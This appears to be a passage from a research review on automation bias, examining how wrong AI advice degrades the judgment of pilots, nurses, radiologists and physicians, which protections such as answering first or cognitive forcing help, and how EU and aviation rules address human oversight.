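By those figures, wrong information raised the stall rate about five times as much as accurate information lowered it. Pilots would stall less often with an aid than without one only if it were right more than about 83% of the time. If it were right 70% of the time, they would stall about 39% of the time. These estimates are rough because the 89% figure may come from very few approaches (eight stalls in nine would give 89%) and because pilots might check a more reliable aid less.

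Wrong information did the most harm when it came from a command display and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. A command display tells the pilot what to do, so she doesn't have to choose a response. If the display tells her only that the ice is on the tail, she has to choose one herself, and in doing so she may notice that the shaking doesn't fit tail icing.

Sarter and Schroeder therefore favored status displays unless the software could be perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot must act at once, as in a stall, even if some of the actions turn out to be wrong. That is reasonable for emergencies in which almost any prompt action is better than none, but harder to accept for icing, where the wrong recovery can itself cause the crash and the reliability of the command therefore matters as much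 as the urgency.

Pilots in such experiments also have little information for judging a particular piece of advice. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, a later study of 30 instructor pilots using an icing aid, attributes automation bias partly to operators being told only how reliable a system is overall. A pilot who knows that the software is right 70% of the time doesn't know whether it is right about the ice currently on her aircraft.

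### Language models in the cockpit

Several newer cockpit assistants use language models to search manuals and answer questions. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 23 volunteer pilots to use one of two assistants in a flight simulator. One was Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, which could draw on the aircraft's manual and other aviation material but responded only to the pilot's questions. The other, LISA, compared the flight data with past accidents and issued short warnings unprompted.

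In the first scenario, the engine produced slightly too little power, and the only safe response was to abandon the takeoff. Every pilot with the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. The second scenario was a takeoff from a mountain airport on a very hot day. Everyone with LISA cleared the mountains, compared with four of the 11 with the chatbot.

By the second scenario, nine of those 11 had stopped using the chatbot. The other two received wrong advice about the flaps, and both crashed. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, but this aircraft's handbook specified fully retracted flaps in those conditions. The chatbot therefore gave the same wrong answer that many pilots were already inclined to choose.

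Arnold and colleagues describe these as the first simulated fatal accidents to result from a language model's false statements. But the reported figures imply that five of the nine pilots who did not ask the chatbot anything in that scenario also crashed, so the two who asked might have crashed anyway. The wrong answer more likely took away a chance to discover their mistake, since a correct answer would have told them to raise the flaps.

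Most of the chatbot group got too little help, because an assistant that only answers questions is of little use to a pilot who hasn't noticed that the engine is weak. LISA gave warnings without being asked, but the experiment didn't test what pilots would do if a warning was wrong. Pilots who get used to obeying short, timely and accurate warnings may react as the pilots with the command display did.

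Models newer than Claude 3 Opus have a related weakness. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests language models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, found that they sometimes left out steps when they repeated a task. They also departed from an aircraft's own procedures when these differed from general aviation knowledge. An experienced pilot may miss this second kind of error, because the general rule will look right to her.

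The US Air Force has tested an AI assistant that runs on an iPad and searches checklists and manuals for guidance within seconds. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes how 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without it. FlightGlobal identifies the pilots as students at the Air Force Test Pilot School. The researchers wanted to know how the assistant affected workload, decisions and pilots' ability to diagnose confusing failures.

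They were still analyzing the data in January 2026, and no results appear to have come out by early December. In CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, Mykel Kochenderfer, whose Stanford laboratory developed the assistant, called such systems a promising way to improve safety. He also said the industry had a long way to go in hardening the technology and establishing trust.

The order of the flights will matter when the results appear, because a pilot who has already met a fault will diagnose it faster the second time, with or without an assistant. Whether the assistant ever gave wrong guidance will also matter. The pilots' questions may be the most useful data on decision autonomy. Captain Jorge Cervantes, a member of the test team, said the flights helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what they asked next under pressure.

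News' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026) reports that Beacon AI flew its assistant, Murdock, for 20 hours on three operational refueling tankers in August and September. The company says that crews keep all authority over decisions. This protects their formal authority, but it does not show whether they would notice a wrong message from Murdock.

### Nurses who became more than 100% worse

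In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods found that misleading AI predictions could make people more than 100% worse at judging which patients were in danger. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten patients as if monitoring them remotely and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. They always saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI notes marking the relevant data, both or neither.

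The percentages measure how much AI changed the gap between people's concern for patients heading for an emergency and their concern for other patients. Suppose nurses working alone rate their concern at an average of 7 for the endangered patients and 3 for the stable ones, a gap of four points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points. If nurses did 100% worse, the gap would disappear and their ratings would no longer distinguish the two groups. If they did 120% worse, they would worry slightly more about the stable patients than about those in danger.

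*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account of their study, reports that people did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The AI did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, so wrong predictions could do harm where the nurses had needed no help.

The researchers call their method Joint Activity Testing. They choose difficult cases, some on which the AI does well, some on which it is mediocre and some on which it fails. People work on the cases with and without the AI, and the researchers examine how human performance changes as the AI's performance gets worse. They keep the results for different levels of AI performance separate because an average can hide a dangerous failure. If 90 cases in 100 showed a 60% improvement and the other ten a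 110% decline, the average would still be a 43% improvement.

Explanatory notes did little to protect the participants. The notes sometimes marked data that contradicted the prediction, but participants' ratings mostly followed the prediction, which the screen displayed as a solid red bar. Notes shown without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect on judgment.

AI Frontiers attributes the results to a change in how people thought, and rules out a lack of effort or a conscious decision to let the AI decide. Its evidence is that participants couldn't reliably recognize whether a prediction was right. But someone who adopted the prediction without examining the vital signs couldn't do so either, so the study doesn't rule out deference. Participants also couldn't visit the patient or consult a colleague, as a nurse on a ward often could.

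### Radiologists with good and bad suggestions

The best evidence on professional experience comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had simulated the AI. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

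| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Of the 12 images with wrong suggestions, the average inexperienced radiologist would have rated two or three correctly, while the average very experienced radiologist would have rated five or six correctly. When the suggestions were right, the three experience groups did almost equally well. A hospital that monitored only its usual accuracy could therefore replace its most experienced radiologists and see no difference until the AI made a mistake.

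The experiment exaggerates how often this would happen, since a real system would not be wrong on 30% of cases and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The table also compares good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how many of these images the same radiologists would have rated correctly without advice.

In another experiment in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. Their misses with the AI were omission errors, since no wrong prompt had misled them about those cancers. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

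AI has nevertheless helped in ordinary breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading or the standard reading of each mammogram by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

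MASAI measured the outcome for patients, so it can't show how independently the radiologists judged each image. The radiologists may have been as poor as the British readers at finding what the AI missed. Women would still benefit if the AI missed few cancers and flagged many that they would have overlooked. A patient could reasonably prefer that arrangement even if her radiologist exercised less independent judgment.

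### Physicians and language models

A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI helps with such tasks, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but it fits the results when Goh and colleagues gave physicians access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones.

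In one trial, fifty physicians worked through complex written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians who had it didn't follow it blindly, and missed most of its potential benefit. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't measure why.

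Another randomized trial tested how physicians respond when a language model is wrong. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and they could choose whether to consult the model's suggestions on six cases. One group was offered ordinary suggestions. For the other group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Physicians exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately than those in the first group.

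The course clearly didn't make the physicians immune. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show this because it had no group of untrained physicians for comparison. Replacing the model with a human adviser might not solve the problem either. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice. The risk to a hospital can still be greater with AI, since one system may give the same wrong advice to every physician who uses it.

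### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people who were not in the military had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in briefly shown images. After each identification, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their identification, and they decided whether to fire.

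When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their performance fell substantially. Seeing the robot in person rather than on a screen made no difference. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. They also felt more confident in a decision when the robot had agreed with it.

A random opinion contains no information, so anyone who is right more than half the time will lose accuracy by following it. But the participants had seen each image only briefly and had no reason to think that the robot's advice was random. Changing an uncertain answer would have been sensible if the advice had been reliable. The experiments show that uncertain people will defer to a robot even when the imagined consequence is a death, but not how often trained personnel would do so with a live video feed,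 other intelligence and a commander to consult.

Studies of actual military personnel are less alarming, though they measured different things. In an experiment described earlier, West Point cadets rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The study of Belgian cadets and officers found a small drop in how responsible participants felt, but did not report how often they followed the AI.

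In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied how experience with AI affects people's use of its advice in a national security task. They surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overestimate their ability.

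If the same pattern holds in the armed forces, a short introduction to an assistant could make personnel more likely to over-rely on it than no introduction would. Horowitz and Kahn's survey can't establish this because they did not randomly assign experience with AI, and people who know more about AI may also differ in education, age or occupation.

### How much expertise protects people

The mammography experiment gives the clearest estimate of how much professional experience protects against wrong advice. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists and 37 among very experienced ones, so the loss was a little more than a third smaller with long experience. The very experienced radiologists did at least as well as the others when the suggestion was right, so they were not avoiding bad suggestions by rejecting good ones too. They were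 probably better at reading mammograms, so they depended less on the AI.

Other studies did not find that experience offers such protection, but they were poorly suited to finding it. According to AI Frontiers, years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but only 12 of the 462 participants in the nursing study were licensed nurses. Arnold and colleagues found no significant effect of age or flying experience among their 23 pilots, too small a group to detect a moderate effect. Among the pathologists described earlier, those with more experience relied less on the AI, but relying less can also mean rejecting good advice.

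Familiarity with the problem may matter more than years in the job. All the pilots in the icing experiment were professionals, but wrong information still did more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Familiarity can also mislead pilots. In the mountain takeoff, their experience with ordinary training aircraft supported the same wrong flap setting that the chatbot recommended. Experts are more likely to catch an error that conflicts with what they know than one that matches their habits.

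These results also complicate the earlier finding that automation bias tends to be weaker when experts do realistic work. The pilots and radiologists were experts, and the advice was wrong often enough to make them suspicious, but they still did badly when it was wrong. They may have lacked a quick way to check it, since a pilot can't inspect the tail during an approach and a radiologist rating a mammogram has no second test to consult.

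Long experience with a system doesn't necessarily teach people where it fails. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily judge how well a system performs over thousands of patients.

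### What happened after months with AI

Expertise can protect people only while they keep it. Budzyń and colleagues investigated whether doctors keep theirs in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking possible growths on the live video. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, Repici and colleagues found that doctors detected at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and in 40.4% when they did not.

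Budzyń and colleagues asked what happened when doctors who used such a system worked without it. They examined the records of 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland, counting only examinations done without AI. There were 795 of these in the three months before AI entered routine use and 648 in the three months after.

The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The association remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

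Lost skill is only one possible cause. The two sets of examinations took place in different months, so the patients may have differed or the clinics may have been busier. Once AI was available, doctors might also have chosen to use it for particular kinds of patients, which would change the group they examined without it. Or they may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had become used to the AI's prompts. What a hospital should do about missed adenomas depends on the cause.

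Budzyń and colleagues come close to measuring Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect, but they compared doctors with their own earlier performance, so the study had no control group to show what would have happened over the same months without AI.

The result has attracted attention partly because there are almost no others like it. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured a loss of clinicians' unaided performance after they had used AI. One result from three months in four clinics is reason for concern, but it can't show whether a lasting loss of skill occurs or whether the same would happen in other professions.

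A stronger study would randomly assign centers to start using AI now or later, and compare the doctors' unaided examinations over the same period. It could then withdraw the AI for several weeks. If detection recovered within a few days, the doctors had probably just been searching less carefully. A slow recovery, or none, would suggest that they had lost some of their skill.

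## Ways to protect independent judgment and what they cost

Regular work without AI might keep doctors' unaided skills from fading. Most of the other protections researchers have proposed change when advice appears, how much of an answer it gives, or what people must do before they can accept it. These protections usually take extra time, and they can lead people to reject good advice.

### Cognitive forcing

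Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick, habitual decision so the person has to think about it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether cognitive forcing would also stop people from accepting an AI's mistakes.

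The researchers showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions of the task, its advice and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing versions, participants had to click to see the advice, answer on their own first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

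When the AI was wrong, participants using the ordinary versions picked its wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With forcing, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost with the ordinary versions.

Overall accuracy at finding the ingredient was nearly the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, these averages imply that forcing made people about five percentage points less accurate when the AI's advice was good.

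Participants found the forcing versions more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked using the system more, also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A crew that picks the interface it likes most might therefore reject the one that protects it best.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. This difference appeared in choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement, but the two groups gained about equally in finding the ingredient alone.

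The benefit may not carry over to other tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among their own three designs, so evidence for choosing one over the others has to come from other experiments.

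### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking the commander for her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's should make her less likely to defer to it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested how long that protection lasts.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read testimony about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI's assessments matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Half of the participants confirmed or changed the AI's assessment before giving their own judgment, while the other half gave their own judgment first.

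In the third case, 66% of those who judged first gave a rating that matched the testimony, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's mistake. After the people who had judged first saw the mistake too, only 43% of them gave a correct final rating, not significantly more than the 34% of the other group who were correct when they responded to the AI.

Few participants adopted the AI's verdict outright. Of the 74 who judged first, ten ended up agreeing with it and 32 were correct, which leaves 32 who settled on "medium". The wrong advice mostly made people unsure of something they had just understood.

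A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, confirmed that seeing the advice first distorts judgment. When the testimony pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had.

Making the commander answer first therefore gives the crew an independent diagnosis, but she may still abandon it a moment later. It would be more useful if the screen kept her answer and reasons next to the assistant's, and any disagreement prompted the crew to check the fan. Agudo and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

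### Making people wait or ask

Adding a delay to an interface is easier than adding a question, and it may have a similar effect if people use the time to form their own view, though they may just wait. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) studied laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, and found that people's trust in an assistant strongly predicted whether they relied on its next answer. They also found that adapting pauses to the user's trust reduced over-reliance. This would take less time than delaying every answer, but the assistant would have to estimate how much its user trusts it.

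Showing advice only when someone asks for it seems to respect autonomy most, because the person decides whether to get help. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 80 people judging whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Participants asked for advice on about 27% of pairs. They followed advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, and their overall accuracy was no better.

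People ask the AI when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to spot its mistakes. On the pairs where they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but missed about as many of its corrections.

### Showing advice only when it disagrees

Kokje and colleagues then tested a stricter design on 86 people. Participants first judged each pair on their own. They saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs.

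Participants kept a correct first judgment 84% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, but they also kept a wrong one 41% of the time when the advice was right. People want a good reason to give up an answer they have committed to, which protects their mistakes as well as their correct answers. Participants could still tell the two situations apart to some extent, since they switched more often when the advice was right.

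Whether this much skepticism improves accuracy depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. At the study's rates, only the AI would be right in about 98 of 1,000 pairs, and only the person in about 56. Compared with always following the AI, people would lose 40 correct decisions by keeping 41% of their 98 wrong answers and gain 47 by keeping 84% of their 56 correct ones. Final accuracy was 93.2%, barely above the AI's own.

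The table compares the errors with those people made when they saw the advice from the start.

| Errors per 1,000 pairs | Advice from the start | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | Not applicable | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

Kokje and colleagues warn that late advice can lead people to reject more good advice. In this experiment, participants rejected less of it overall, though the two designs did not differ significantly in total accuracy. The more serious weakness is the 19 shared mistakes. Participants knew that advice appeared only when the AI disagreed, so its absence gave them the false impression that the answer had been checked.

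If a better AI were right on 99% of pairs and people kept the same habits, they would be right on about 95%, compared with 99% if they accepted all its advice. Kokje and colleagues still favor late advice for high-risk work such as passport control, where they prefer too much skepticism to too little.

### Offering evidence or several options

An assistant can also hold back its conclusion and show what it has found. It might display the fan's power record and the airflow reading, or list a failed fan and a blocked duct as possible causes, with the test that would distinguish them. The status display in the icing experiment worked this way.

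Holding back part of an answer has had mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. All received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations, which left people to fill in the gaps, made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions than no explanation did. Full explanations, which people could check completely, worked better still.

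More information doesn't always help, either. Kokje and colleagues let another 77 people choose to see the AI's percentage rating of how similar two faces were. Those who viewed it tended to reject the AI's advice, including when it was right. The rating came with no explanation they could check against the photographs.

The commander has to spend time reading the evidence, and she loses some of the benefit of the assistant's skill if she draws a worse conclusion from it than the assistant would have. A short list also may not include the true cause, so she needs a way to add "something else" and keep looking.

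### Training with seeded errors

In a simulator, instructors can give the commander a wrong diagnosis and see how she responds. Afterwards they can show her the correct diagnoses she abandoned.

Very few errors may be enough to identify who needs this protection. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) gave 147 people a 20-minute series of logic puzzles with an AI's help. The researchers deliberately inserted wrong recommendations, which they call probe questions. Two probes were enough to predict, with 92% accuracy, whether a person was in the half of the group that over-relied more on the AI. Easy puzzles worked best as probes, since most people who are paying attention will catch an obvious mistake. Personality questionnaires did not improve the prediction.

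The probes were meant to measure over-reliance, not to cure it. It is unclear whether practice at catching planted errors makes people better at catching real ones, and the physicians who accepted a language model's errors after a 20-hour course are a reason for doubt. A simple warning may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that, in experiments where people classified invented tissue samples with a biased AI, warnings made them less likely to adopt its bias.

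Seeding errors during a real mission would be much riskier than in a simulator. The crew might act on a false diagnosis before anyone could stop them, or dismiss a true one as another drill.

### Practicing without the assistant

Practicing without AI help is the most direct way to counter skill loss, and it also helps a commander remain able to do something other than approve whatever appears on the screen. The colonoscopy study is a reason to practice this way, but it doesn't show how often, so nobody knows yet whether one unaided exercise a month would be enough for a Mars crew.

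People perform worse while they practice without AI, sometimes by a lot. In an earlier puzzle experiment by Swaroop's group, people under time pressure scored 51% without AI and about 75% with it. An agency would therefore want crews to practice on simulated faults, or on real ones that can wait. The commander could diagnose a minor fault alone, write down her answer and then open the assistant's. Her written answers would also show whether her skills were slipping.

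### Adapting help to the person and the deadline

That earlier experiment is the main test of these protections under time pressure. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked 316 people to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules. Some saw the AI's advice first, and others answered before seeing it. Half the participants also saw two timers, one counting down the 20-minute session and the other showing a suggested time of one minute for each decision.

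| | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle, no clocks | 76 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Time per puzzle, with clocks | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Over-reliance, no clocks | 41% | 36% |
| Over-reliance, with clocks | 59% | 44% |
| Accuracy score, with clocks | 74% | 76% |

Without the clocks, the order in which people saw the advice made no significant difference. With them, people who saw the advice first worked faster and followed it more often when it was wrong, while accuracy stayed about the same. At those speeds, they would finish 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with 22 for the others, so a clinic with a long queue might reasonably show the advice first. A crew with one scrubber gains nothing from saving 14 seconds unless they are about to run out of time.

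Some of this over-reliance was also fairly harmless. The researchers counted people as over-relying not only when they accepted a wrong medicine, but also when they accepted one that worked even though a better one existed.

An exploratory analysis suggested that whether people should see the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer depends on the person. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people who tended to over-rely on the AI scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The others did about as well either way, and were faster with the advice first.

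The 2025 study tested this idea on 526 new participants, using two probes to sort them. For those who over-relied, the system hid its recommendation whenever it was uncertain. They finished three percentage points above the AI's accuracy, versus three points below when the advice always came first. But the adapted help did not significantly improve accuracy across all participants, and it slowed those who did not over-rely from about 44 seconds per puzzle to 51.

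The test also favored the system, because the researchers set it to be uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. People would need little protection from a real assistant that could do this. But an assistant that was confidently wrong about the fan would show its diagnosis to the people most likely to accept it.

Other adaptive systems have done better in less pressured tasks. According to Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca and colleagues trained a system to choose between giving a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer. In experiments, 316 and 964 people chose exercise programs for fictitious patients, and the version trained for accuracy led to better decisions than always giving the answer. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) used skin sensors and mouse movements to detect mental overload. People were right 62% of the time when they got help at those moments,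 compared with 51% when the timing was deliberately wrong and 55% when it was random. Badly timed help also caused stress.

Adaptation reduces the user's autonomy in a way that accuracy scores don't measure. If the assistant classifies the commander as over-reliant on it and hides a diagnosis from her, it determines what she may know. She should at least be able to see that it is withholding information, and to view that information if she chooses.

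### Which protections fit the cabin emergency

Suppose again, using invented times, that the commander needs one minute to read the diagnosis and six to test the fan. Writing down her own diagnosis takes another two minutes, and comparing the evidence for two possible causes takes three.

| Protection | With 20 minutes of safe air | With 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Yes | Only a quick guess |
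| A 30-second delay | Yes, but answering first uses the time better | No |
| Advice only on disagreement | Possible, but risky | No |
| Evidence for two causes | Yes | One decisive reading at most |
| Seeded errors and unaided practice | Before the emergency | Before the emergency |

If she has 20 minutes, she can write down her diagnosis, read the assistant's, compare the evidence and test the fan, which takes 12 minutes in total. A forced pause would only use up air if she had three minutes. To protect her judgment, she would then have to rely on her training and any safe temporary step that gives her more time, such as moving everyone to another module.

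Showing advice only when the assistant disagrees with her works poorly in the cabin, even when there is time. If she and the assistant both blame the fan because they rely on the same faulty sensor, she gets no warning, and the silence looks like confirmation. Hiding a diagnosis from four people who are running short of air would also be hard to justify.

Unlike a person working alone, a crew of four can get an independent judgment with almost no delay. The flight engineer can work from the readings and the outlet, without looking at the assistant's screen, while the commander reads its diagnosis. They then compare answers. This requires that the crew can spare him and that he gives his answer before she announces hers. The experiments on answering first tested people alone, so applying their results to a crew is an extrapolation.

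Drills should include some slow, careful diagnoses as well as fast ones. In another experiment in the 2024 paper, people who had worked under a time limit kept their hurried habits after the limit was removed.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets two main duties for "high-risk" systems, according to an explainer from SAIG. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the organizations using them must assign competent, trained staff to do so. The article names automation bias, or over-reliance on a system's output, as a danger to that oversight.

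These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is August 2, 2028 (EDRi, *AI Omnibus analysis*, 2026). The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

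Article 14 doesn't specify how a designer should counter automation bias. A hospital could tell its radiologists about the bias and still show them every AI suggestion beside the image. According to the Harvard account, Buçinca argues that human oversight can fail unless someone deliberately designs how the person and the AI interact.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules, partly to implement the Act's requirements. EASA divides AI systems into levels. At Level 1, the AI assists a person who decides. At Level 2, it can decide and act under human oversight. The person keeps full control at this level and can override the system at any moment, according to a summary of the guidance by the website mefby. EASA has since proposed guidance for Level 3, where the AI may operate with little or no human intervention and the person may be remote or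 absent.

Most of these measures are still guidance or proposals. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply its general framework to particular areas of aviation.

NASA requires that the crew of a spacecraft be able to manually override higher-level software and automation, including automatic aborts and configuration changes, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The crew must also be able to steer the craft manually, except during the part of the ascent through the atmosphere when the loads on the vehicle cancel out the benefit.

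If the software shut down the scrubber by itself, the override requirement would let the commander turn it back on if doing so was safe. The requirement helps her much less when the assistant only recommends the shutdown, because she already has the authority to refuse.

### Whether a human decision-maker only takes the blame

Critics of human oversight argue that requiring a person to approve each decision may change only who gets blamed. If the repair fails, the agency can blame the commander for approving it, even though she had only three minutes to consider a single diagnosis that she couldn't test. On this view, the requirement is worse than useless because it also takes pressure off the engineers to make the assistant safer.

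Catalonia's prisons show why the worry is reasonable. Officials there use an algorithm called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. They see its rating first, then confirm or change it. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagree with the algorithm only 3.2% of the time, though only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials probably don't know the 18% figure.

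The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that the officials defer to the algorithm. Most of the ratings may be for low-risk inmates and may be right, and a "high risk" rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone will probably reoffend. But an outsider can't tell from 97% agreement whether the officials check the ratings or just approve them.

Defenders of the requirement can reply that it adds control if the person has time, separate evidence and a workable alternative. For example, a commander who has felt air moving at the outlet can stop a repair that the software would have carried out. She may also be the only safeguard against a fault that engineers did not foresee, and removing her because she rarely catches ordinary errors would remove that safeguard.

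An agency can find out which description fits by testing whether trained crews catch planted errors under realistic deadlines. If they catch most of the errors, it is fair to hold a commander partly responsible for those she misses. If they catch almost none, the agency knew before launch that her approval could not be relied on to catch errors, and responsibility for a bad repair lies mainly with the people who designed the procedure and accepted the test result.
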